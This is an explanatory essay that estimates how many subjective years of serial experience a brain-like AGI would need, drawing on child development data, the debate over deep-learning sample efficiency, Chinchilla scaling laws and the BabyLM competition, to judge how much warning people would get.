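# How much serial experience a brain-like AI would need, and whether its training could be compressed

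## What is serial experience, and why does it matter how much a brain-like AI would need?

Serial experience is experience that a single learner must go through in order, because each part builds on what came before. People need a lot of it. A child needs about two decades of waking life, in a body and among other people, to become a competent adult, and nobody has found a way to do it in two years. By contrast, AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, trained for 14 days. Steven Byrnes (2021) uses that figure in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* as a benchmark for how fast a big training run can go.

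How long a brain-like AI would take to learn matters mostly because it affects how much warning people would get. If such a system went from newborn to adult level in two weeks at an even pace, it would be about level with a toddler on the second day and a ten-year-old at the end of the first week. Outsiders would have little chance to notice, let alone respond. Such a fast change from unimpressive to human-level or beyond is called "abrupt arrival." Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, expects something close to this, and guesses that training would take a couple of weeks. If the same training took fifteen years, people would have time to test the system, argue about it and pass laws. But they might not notice it, because a company can keep a long project secret and a machine with a toddler's skills may not attract much attention.

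Nobody has built a brain-like AI, so estimates of its training time rely on indirect evidence from child development, ordinary machine learning and computer hardware, and on a fair amount of argument.

### What "brain-like" means

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with human-level general ability that learns and thinks by the same principles as the human brain, though it need not copy neurons. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, sorts the routes to human-level AI into three: systems that engineers build from the ground up, systems based loosely on the principles of the brain, and whole brain emulation, which reproduces a particular person's brain in a computer. Brain-like AGI belongs to the second group. A successful emulation of an adult would already have that adult's memories and skills and so would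 need no childhood, whereas a brain-like AGI would start with only the ability to learn and would have to acquire its knowledge and skills through experience.

Engineers also have to choose whether to simulate a newborn's neurons in detail or work out what algorithm the neurons are running and program that directly. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a small circuit called a central pattern generator, in which perhaps 30 neurons pass a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or write one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ), and get the same rhythm with far less computation. Byrnes expects engineers to program the algorithm directly for the brain as a whole, too. That would reduce the computation needed for each second of the learner's experience, but it would not by itself reduce how many seconds the learner needs.

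A system "learns from scratch" if it starts with no useful learned content and acquires all of it within one lifetime or one training run. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, revised January 2026) gives an empty flash drive as its simplest example, since you can't get anything useful from it until you store something on it. A neural network with random starting weights is a more interesting example. The learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the learning rate in each region can all be innate and complicated, so a system that learns from scratch is not necessarily a blank slate.

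Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), he calls this part the Steering Subsystem because it sends the reward signals that steer the learning. It also holds ready-made reactions, such as a mouse's flight from a dark shape expanding overhead. Engineers would have to supply their own steering system, and a bad one could waste a great deal of experience. For example, a learner whose only built-in drive is curiosity might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds while ignoring people and technology. Byrnes suspects it would also need a built-in attraction to things like human speech.

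Much of what the learning parts acquire is a world model, a predictor of what will happen next that the learner can use to plan or to imagine events that haven't happened. People keep building theirs throughout life, learning new skills without a separate training phase and mostly without losing old ones. Researchers call this continual learning. A brain-like AGI would do it too, so its training would have no natural endpoint. We have to choose one, and when estimating warning time, the sensible choice is the competence of a human adult.

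### Premises that people dispute

Many well-informed people reject the premises of this scenario. When Byrnes set them out in 2021, he listed them as assumptions and added that he didn't exactly believe them. He assumed that human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which looks like a learning algorithm, and that this algorithm differs from deep neural networks in kind, not just in architecture. Nobody understands the algorithm yet, but he assumed that somebody eventually would. For simplicity, he also assumed that no other line of research would reach transformative AI first, which was easier to accept in 2021 than it is now.

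The idea that the cortex learns from scratch has serious opponents. Byrnes counts among them evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. Other people describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, so that a baby's cortex starts out more like a trained network than a random one. If they are right, childhood is only the last part of a much longer training process, and a machine that began from random settings might need far more than twenty years of experience. Byrnes also has allies, such as the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who has endorsed the idea. But Byrnes thinks most neuroscientists haven't considered the question in this form, so neither side can cite a consensus.

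On whether people could understand the algorithm, Byrnes mainly argues that learning rules are much simpler than the things they produce. The method that trains an artificial network is fairly short to describe, while the trained network is very complicated. By analogy, researchers would need to understand the brain's learning rules, but not everything an adult brain has learned. That seems right, but it leaves a good deal of innate wiring to deal with, since neuroscientists distinguish about 180 areas in the human cortex. Byrnes answers that engineers could copy what they need from the neuroscience literature, which has not persuaded critics who think the job will take centuries. He forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less, which is honest but too uncertain to be much use for planning.

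The premise about deep learning bears most directly on training time. Sample efficiency means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If the brain's algorithm is different in kind from deep learning, human sample efficiency is the natural first guess for a machine that runs it. Some researchers think instead that the cortex does roughly what today's networks do. In that case, the enormous data requirements of today's networks are a better guide.

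### Three ways to count time

Suppose you play a language course of sixty one-hour recorded lessons at double speed and can still follow it. You take in sixty hours of lessons in thirty hours. The sixty hours are subjective time, which counts the learner's own experience, and the thirty are wall-clock time, which counts the hours that pass on an ordinary clock. The speed-up factor is the ratio of subjective to wall-clock time, here 2. The slower of the listener and the player limits this factor, so someone who could follow at triple speed can still only reach double if the app goes no faster.

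The lessons are also serial, since lesson 40 assumes the grammar of lesson 39. If sixty friends take one lesson each, they will finish within the hour, but none of them will speak the language. They have parallel experience, meaning that several learners gather different experience at the same time, though strictly the term refers to copies of one learner. People can pool what they know only slowly, by talking and writing. Copies of a program might do better by merging, which means combining what several copies have learned into one learner. And if the course ends with a week's stay with a host family, faster playback won't shorten that week.

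By the usual convention, as the research group Epoch AI explains it, a subjective second for a machine is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so if a language model processes three or four thousand words in a second, that counts as about a thousand subjective seconds.

That convention counts total experience, regardless of order. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts AlphaStar's training at 10,000 subjective lifetimes of about a billion seconds each. Over 14 days, that is roughly eight million subjective seconds per clock second, a rate reached by running a great many games in parallel. The total therefore doesn't show how much of the experience had to come in sequence, which may be the whole difficulty for a brain-like learner.

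Cotra's draft report is also the source of the "lifetime anchor", the best-known attempt to use a human upbringing as a yardstick for machine training. She starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32, or about 30 subjective years, and asks whether roughly that amount (her median was a thousand times more) could train a transformative AI, one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She gave this route 5% weight. That figure is about computation under the methods of 2020, not the chance that a brain-like learner needs thirty years. One of her reasons for doubt was that companies could already afford such a run, and none had produced a transformative AI. Byrnes replies that they couldn't have run the right algorithm because nobody has found it. If his premises are right, Cotra's argument does lose its force, but she didn't accept them.

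### Adding up the training time

The pieces fit into one line of arithmetic:

T = n × [Y / (p × s) + r]

T is the total wall-clock time spent on training, in years. The other terms need a little more care.

- **Y** is the number of subjective years that one full run needs, leaving out anything counted under r. How much experience a person uses is the obvious starting point, and whether a machine with the brain's algorithm would need as much is the next thing to ask. Y could also shrink if engineers built in pretrained components, parts such as a vision system or a language model that have already been through their own training.
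- **s** is the speed-up factor. It depends on whether the learner could run faster than a human brain and on whether its world could run faster than the real one, and the lower of the two speeds wins.
- **p** is the gain from parallel copies, which is not the number of copies. A hundred copies that all learn the same thing give a p of about 1. The order of learning matters here as well as the merging: if half of Y has to happen in sequence, p can't get above 2 even with a million copies.
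- **r** is the part of each run that can only happen in real time, in calendar years. The host family goes here. So would a long apprenticeship in a physical robot, if the learner turned out to need one.
- **n** is the number of full runs that developers make one after another. Runs made side by side don't add to it.

For example, if Y = 20 years, s = 10, p = 1, r = 0 and n = 1, then T = 20 / (1 × 10) = 2 years. These values illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

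Raising s from 10 to 100 cuts the two years to about ten weeks. But if r is one year, the same improvement only cuts the total from 3 years to 1.2, and no computer, however fast, can bring it below 1. Byrnes considers a case like this, in which an AI must spend tens of thousands of hours operating a real robot and talking with people. Ten thousand hours is a little over a year, even running round the clock. He thinks this case is very unlikely, and expects the AI to learn mostly from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end.

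The n at the front matters because developers who discover at the end of a two-year run that something went wrong early on may face another two years. Byrnes guesses that one or two full runs would be enough, with many smaller experiments beforehand, and he expects that developers could often repair a half-trained model instead of starting from scratch. He cites the language model GPT-3, which he believes had a single full run with settings extrapolated from smaller ones. But researchers could predict fairly well from small trials how that kind of system would behave at large scale. Whether a brain-like learner would be as predictable is unknown, since important faults might only show up late in its training.

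T covers only training. Developers also have to write, debug and speed up the code before the first full run. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes expects this work and the training together to add only a couple of years once a working algorithm exists.

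## How much experience does a person use on the way to adult competence?

We can start estimating Y, the subjective years in one full training run, from a human upbringing. The usual figure of about twenty years includes a good deal of sleep, as well as time spent growing, waiting and repeating experiences, so it's worth counting more carefully.

A person who is awake for 15 hours a day has 15 × 365 × 20 ≈ 110,000 waking hours by age 20. This estimate is slightly too high because small children sleep more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun counts 16,000 waking hours in the first four years, or about 11 a day. Knoche, in an essay on sample efficiency, counts about 56,000 by age 12, and adding eight years at 15 hours a day brings the total to about 100,000. At 24 hours a day, 100,000 to 110,000 hours take between 11 and 12.5 years, so a machine that never slept could live through a person's whole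 waking youth in about 12 subjective years.

### Words and steps

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes an average of 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 220 million over 110,000 hours. He gives no source for the 2,000, but developmental psychologists have measured something close to it, often by putting a small recorder in a child's chest pocket for the day and using software to estimate how many adult words were spoken nearby. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews studies of children up to five and reports averages from 972 to 2,729 words an hour, a range that includes Patel's figure.

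Individual children vary a lot more. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports a mean of 17,267 adult words a day for 84 two-year-olds, with a range of 4,228 to 34,418. Over the 7,300 days to age 20, the mean rate would give 126 million words, the lowest 31 million and the highest 251 million. The extremes shouldn't be taken literally, since some of the spread must come from quiet days in talkative homes, and a teenager's day is very different from a toddler's.

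The recorders also don't capture reading. At three or four words a second, an hour of reading a day between the ages of 8 and 20 adds about 55 million words. So 200 million words is a fair round estimate, though many people must reach adulthood with half that or less.

Learning to walk takes a lot of practice. Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months at free play, and reported in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The steps came in short bursts along irregular paths, so the infants were also practising starting, stopping and turning. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* gives 14,208 steps and 102 falls a day, which is six hours at those rates, while *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives about 9,000 steps a day. An infant who kept up either daily figure from 12 to 19 months would take two or three million steps. At six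 hours a day, that is about 1,300 hours of practice, or a little over 1% of the waking time before age 20.

### Bits taken in and bits kept

Two estimates of a person's "lifetime data" differ by nearly thirteen orders of magnitude, but both could be right because they count different things. The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at 10^20 bits, which, according to Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), covers every impulse the brain's neurons conduct in a lifetime. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about how the language works.

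Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The retina compresses this signal, and the million fibres of the optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits a second. The everyday rate is probably lower. LeCun assumed 80 bits a second per fibre, but recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10. Using the lower figure and allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, Knoche estimates 12 million bits a second for the pair.

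The next drop is much bigger. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how much information people's behaviour carries, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, that excludes how hard she hits the keys. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she works at about 10 bits a second. Memorising runs at a similar rate. A champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is about 5 bits a second.

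People remember less than that. In a 1986 paper that Merkle summarises, the psychologist Thomas Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and took a test minutes or days later. The experimenters often also tested people who had never seen the material, so he could subtract lucky guesses. He divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent on the material and got about 2 bits a second, whatever the material was.

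There are about 4 × 10^8 seconds in 110,000 hours, which gives these totals:

| What the estimate counts | Bits per waking second | Bits by age 20 | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from the cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 6 × 10^17 | 80 million |
| Most that one optic nerve could carry | 100 million | 4 × 10^16 | 5 million |
| Likely traffic in both optic nerves | 12 million | 5 × 10^15 | 600,000 |
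| Behaviour, or deliberate memorising | 10 | 4 × 10^9 | 0.5 |
| 200 million words, at 5 bits each | 2.5 | 10^9 | 0.1 |
| What people remember | 2 | 8 × 10^8 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge of how a language works | 0.03 | 1.25 × 10^7 | 0.0015 |

Critics object mainly to the figure of 10 bits a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a vastly higher rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, in lower-level neural control and in the surroundings. Landauer also didn't measure how much a person stores in learning to ride a bicycle. So the totals for behaviour and memory are probably too low for a learner with a body, though nobody knows by how much.

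Zheng and Meister address unconscious visual learning with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which rewired their visual cortex to some extent. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that fact perfectly is worth log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good argument about storage, but the kittens had to live among the stripes to learn those 2 bits, so a bit count is a poor guide to the hours of experience needed.

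The same caution applies to language. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about language, with a plausible range of 0.8 million to 41 million. Meanings account for 12 million of those bits, assuming 40,000 words and idioms at about 300 bits each, while grammar accounts for only about 700. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, a learner could store 12.5 million bits in about 1,700 hours, or four months of 15-hour days. Children take many years, presumably spending most of that time working out what to store, from speech in which words are rarely explained and many hardly ever come up.

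### How much of the time goes on learning?

Some of the two decades has little to do with experience, because a child's body has to grow and the brain keeps maturing into the twenties. A machine could start with all its hardware in place, so it could skip any delay caused only by an immature brain. That delay is hard to measure in people because age and experience increase together. If a ten-year-old can't follow an argument, the cause could be her immature brain or her having only ten years of experience, and observing her won't show which. Slow maturation might even help learning, if some abilities have to stabilize before others can build on them.

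Twelve years of school, at roughly 1,000 hours a year, come to 12,000 hours, about a ninth of the waking total. Children also learn during the other 98,000 hours, and they learn to walk, talk and get on with people mostly outside lessons. Later skills can be very quick to learn. Patel reckons that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The lessons are short because the teenager already knows about roads, objects and other people's intentions.

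Repetition is hard to subtract for the same reason. Adolph's infants rarely took the same path twice, so even two million steps involve less repetition than the number suggests. Idle time is easier to subtract. Most childhoods include thousands of hours of waiting around and half-watching television, which a well-planned upbringing for a machine could leave out. Nobody has measured how much of a childhood could be cut without loss. Half seems possible, but that is a guess.

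Able teenagers offer more direct evidence. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes calls Cotra's 30 subjective years "way overkill", because the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and didn't spend every minute learning efficiently. He gives no data, but few people would deny that such teenagers exist. By 15 they have been awake for 70,000 to 80,000 hours, or about eight to nine years.

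However, they are a tiny group that we notice because they succeeded. They show what a human brain can do in 15 years, not what a typical one does. Their rarity matters less for machines than for people, since a developer needs only one good learner and can copy it. But developers would first have to find the settings that make a learner unusually quick, and nobody knows what those are in people.

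The amount of experience needed also depends on the skill. Teenagers excel at programming, mathematics and chess, where feedback is quick and the rules are explicit. It's much harder to think of a 15-year-old who could run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. Even prodigies seem to save most of their time in the later years, since no baby has held a conversation at six months. So these teenagers are good evidence that technical work doesn't require 30 years of experience, but weaker evidence about adult competence as a whole.

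### People who go without some kinds of experience

Byrnes says that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain, though he notes that he hasn't double-checked the figure and that the calculation is controversial. If he's right, a person born blind grows up on about 1% of the usual input. Yet he points out that blind people are basically as smart and competent as sighted people, except where sight is directly relevant. He cites no studies, but the claim is hard to dispute, since blind people work as lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. The huge totals at the top of the table therefore can't be a measure of what a learner needs.

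Byrnes says the same of deafblind people, but there is less evidence for it. Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. She then communicated with little more than home-made gestures until a teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived when she was six, and she later earned a degree from Radcliffe College. Her life shows how much a person can learn through touch. But people born deafblind often have other impairments with the same cause, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the missing input.

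A learner also seems able to do without most physical practice. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles, never walk unaided, so they miss those millions of steps, yet their intelligence is typically normal. The Irish writer Christy Brown had such severe cerebral palsy that he wrote and painted with his left foot. But a child who can't walk can usually still look where she likes, ask for things and see what happens, so we can't infer from these cases how someone would develop with no way of acting on the world.

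Language is different, because a child can miss very little input, measured in bits, and still be affected for life. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and if nobody around them signs and hearing aids don't help enough, they can go for years without a language they can properly take in, even though they still see, move and play. In the 1990s the linguist Rachel Mayberry tested two groups of deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language in late childhood. For one group it was their first language. The other group had grown up hearing and learned English before losing their hearing, and they were better at recalling long, complex signed sentences. Both groups had started signing at the same age, so the difference came from having had some language early on.

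Patel uses deaf people to make a different argument, that even 200 million words is more than a person needs, because people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer. He may be right, since a deaf child can't easily overhear a conversation in the next room. But he doesn't count the words they take in, and a child in a signing family sees language all day. The table does show that 200 million words amount to less than a millionth of the data carried by the optic nerves, yet a child can do well without sight but not without language.

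Childhood isn't shorter in any of these cases. A blind child, for example, has about as many waking hours as a sighted one and takes about as many years to grow up. The cases are evidence that a learner can manage with far less information per hour. That would make a machine's training data easier to supply, but it wouldn't by itself reduce Y.

### A range for Y

For an AI that learns at a human rate, a defensible range for Y is about 4 to 12 waking years. The top end is the waking time in an ordinary upbringing to age 20. Eight or nine years is the best-supported figure for technical work, because able 15-year-olds have done such work. The bottom end assumes that those teenagers could have done without about half of their waking hours, which no one has tested. Four waking years is about 35,000 hours, roughly as long as an eight-year-old has been awake, and no eight-year-old has the competence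 of an adult. If the AI also needed something like sleep, in human proportions, the range would rise to about 6 to 20 years.

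## Would a machine using the brain's learning algorithm need as much experience as a person?

The range of 4 to 12 waking years is based on people. It applies to a machine only if the machine learns about as much from an hour of experience as a person does, and today's AI systems learn far less. A person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train large open language models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly 100,000 times as much.

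Byrnes thinks this comparison is irrelevant. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he argues that similar learning algorithms running on similar data should produce similarly capable models, so a machine with the brain's algorithm should be about as sample-efficient as a brain, however much data today's networks need. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026) argues that today's networks are less wasteful with data than they look. Knoche attributes most of the sample-efficiency gap between networks and brains to prior knowledge, the brain's size and unfair comparisons, and expects developers to close the rest with familiar methods that use more computation. Patel, writing the same month, thinks the gap is real and that bigger models can't close it.

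Patel's view supports Byrnes's argument. If nobody can make today's networks as efficient as people by scaling them up, the brain must be learning differently, and a machine that copied it might be as efficient. If Knoche is right, there may be no special algorithm to copy, and each subjective year of human-like learning could take a lot of computation, which would lower the speed-up factor s.

### The teenage driver

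A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours according to Patel, or 30 according to Byrnes. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves on public roads, and Tesla's customers had covered about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. If the cars averaged 30 miles an hour, which is my guess, Waymo's had driven for about 7 million hours and Tesla's for about 330 million. Using Patel's figure, that is over 300,000 times as long as a teenager needs for Waymo, and over 16 million times as long for Tesla.

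Knoche objects that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of pretraining. By 16 she has been awake for a little over 80,000 hours. If we count all of them as practice, Waymo's ratio falls to about 80 and Tesla's to about 4,000. Patel also counts the 16 years and still puts the gap at 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Tesla's ratio is within that range, and Waymo's comes closer if we add the billions of miles it has driven in simulation.

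Even these ratios probably overstate the gap. Fleets accumulate miles by carrying passengers, and most of those miles are uneventful, so we don't know how many the software needed. The companies are also aiming for a much higher standard than that of new teenage drivers, who crash often.

Knoche thinks hardware explains much of the remaining gap. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If one synapse counts as one parameter, which is a very rough convention, the teenager's network is more than 4,000 times as big as the car's.

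Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's whole history. In his reply to Knoche, he proposes a fairer test, in which any known general-purpose learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would end up driving like a person. If one could, he thinks somebody would have used it, since that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

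Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an agent that plans inside its own world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But two years is about 17,500 hours behind the wheel, several hundred times as much practice as a teenager gets. He also concedes that researchers are missing some ideas about how to train a world model that transfers to new tasks. So even if the agent learned to drive this way, it wouldn't pass Byrnes's test.

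Nobody seems to have run that test in full, so Byrnes is inferring the result from what companies haven't done, which is a fairly good inference given how much money they have spent on the problem. Robots are a second case. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to make robots good at complex, open-ended work. A stationary robot arm can take its instructions from a large computer elsewhere, so a small onboard computer is a less plausible explanation for its poor performance.

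### What people bring to a new task

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge by making some of it useless. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made other versions by redrawing the game without changing its layout or goal. Each version had 120 players, who were told only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

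| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Turned the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways | about 3 |
| Reversed the arrow keys | about 3 |
| Made ladders harder to climb | 3.6 |
| Drew objects as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Filled empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Gave objects misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
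| Filled empty space with textures and gave every platform and ladder a different look | 7.6 |
| Hid the plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 |
| Hid all the visual cues about objects at once | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original, and they explored almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

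Prior knowledge matters a great deal, as Knoche says, but the same experiment suggests that it doesn't explain the whole gap. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, needed about 4 million either way. Removing the familiar pictures cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The agent couldn't attempt the larger game, so we can't calculate the same ratio for the version that took people 20 minutes.

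There are two reasons not to make too much of the remaining 600-fold gap. The players still knew that things fall, that keys move a character and that games have goals. The agent also dates from 2018, and newer ones, including EfficientZero V2, can beat the usual human score on many Atari games after two hours of play.

The estimate of Y depends on when people acquire this knowledge. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have some notion of objects at about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly by 18 to 24 months. Y already includes anything a child learns after birth, so the estimate wouldn't increase because a brain-like machine had to learn it too. Only knowledge that the child is born with could be missing from Y.

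### Did evolution do the pretraining?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which is right if you store each letter as a full byte.) The largest language models take up terabytes, and the brain has about 25,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, so evolution can't have encoded a trained network in the genome, or anything close to one. Patel suggests that it instead found good settings and loss functions (the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce).

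That seems right about the synapses, but a small amount of inherited information can still save a lot of experience. Dubey and colleagues found that their agent took nearly twice as long when similar objects no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and therefore tends to treat similar-looking things alike. A programmer can build in that assumption with a few lines of code. The genome could also hold several hundred times the 12.5 million bits that an adult knows about a language. Nobody thinks it contains English vocabulary, but its size doesn't rule out a fair amount of inherited knowledge about objects, faces or other people.

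Language shows how hard it is to separate an inherited head start from a better algorithm. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model that had never seen a grammatical sentence wouldn't start producing them. Byrnes takes this as evidence that brains don't learn mainly by imitation, but someone who believes grammar is inherited could cite the same example. The difference matters for a machine because engineers who copied only the general learning algorithm might leave the inherited grammar out.

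Innate rewards are another possible explanation for the efficiency gap. Knoche finds the best evidence in curiosity, which developers can give agents as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57, which used such bonuses, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark, including some in which ordinary agents rarely find a reward. Curiosity is fairly simple to program, but Knoche thinks developers would need some computation to rediscover the more specific human drives, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find them. He reads Byrnes as doubting that rewards explain much of the gap.

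Patel has another reply to the idea that evolution did the pretraining. Suppose the trillions of tokens in a language model's training only bring it level with a newborn. It should then learn new skills with as few examples and attempts as an educated person needs, but developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, and the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice problem. Knoche counters that a good model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. Both can be right, because the model can use the notation during a conversation without any lasting change to its parameters. People's brains undergo lasting changes all the time as they learn, and a brain-like AGI would have to learn this way too.

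### Can a bigger network make up the difference?

Bigger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance. Knoche therefore thinks the brain's size helps explain its efficiency with data. Evolution could add synapses, which use some energy, but it couldn't give a child more than a childhood's worth of data. Patel replies that the researchers' own formula limits how much size can help.

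The formula comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results.

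Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. Suppose we have a fixed amount of computation and want the lowest loss. If we raise N by 1%, we have to cut D by about 1%. The parameter term, A/N^a, then falls by about a% of itself, and the data term, B/D^b, rises by about b% of itself. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a times as large as the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let N grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the total loss is back where it started. Because the data term depends on D^b, we can divide the amount of data by

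(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, give about 7.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large model would still need about 200 billion tokens to match it, roughly 1,000 times the number of words a person takes in. Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. He is right about A, B and E, which cancel out, but the exponents matter a lot. If both were 0.1, unlimited size would cut the data needed about 1,000-fold. Nobody has measured exponents that low for these models,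 so his claim holds for the published figures.

The limit applies only to learners that follow this formula with these exponents. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to one kind of network, the transformer, trained in one way. A different algorithm could have a different curve. *Foom & Doom 1* gives an example from 2020, when researchers compared transformers with an older type of network and got different curves. So Patel's calculation is a good argument against expecting human efficiency from larger versions of today's models, but it isn't a forecast of how much experience a brain-like AGI would need.

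The formula is also uncertain at a brain's ratio of data to parameters. A person has about one word of experience for every 750,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because they had done unexpectedly badly. Ordinary training of huge networks on very little data might therefore work even worse than the formula predicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice about how to split computation between parameters and data, but *Skaling* (2026) reports that a rival formula mostly gives better predictions outside the range of the fitted runs.

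Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that the training method needs to change. He proposes training networks with trillions of parameters on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, making very large adjustments at each step. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and then, if he's right, settle into a solution that generalises much as people do. He calls the proposal speculative. He also points out that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people can. If so, equal loss doesn't mean equal understanding, and a learner that ignored trivia might need much less text than the formula implies.

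Knoche describes some less radical ways of saving data. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of fresh text. In another method, a model learns from pairs of related documents and generates new ones, which gave up to about 60% of the benefit of 20 times more unique text. If repetition and unlimited model size combined perfectly, which they may not, they would cut Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to about 50 billion, still 250 times as many as a person encounters.

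Knoche and Gwern both doubt that the brain's learning rule is much better than backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each parameter. The biologically plausible alternatives that researchers have tried do no better than backpropagation, and usually do worse. But those alternatives are guesses about how the brain learns, and Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, so their poor results are stronger evidence against the guesses than against the brain's actual learning rule.

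### Learning from a child's share of data

Researchers can also address the dispute directly, by giving machines only as much data as a child gets. BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on small amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules, which allow up to 100 million words in the main track, about what a 12-year-old has heard, and 10 million in a smaller one. After the first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning entries had outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and short language tasks, which are a long way from general competence, but few people would have predicted even that result from the 100,000-fold gap in data.

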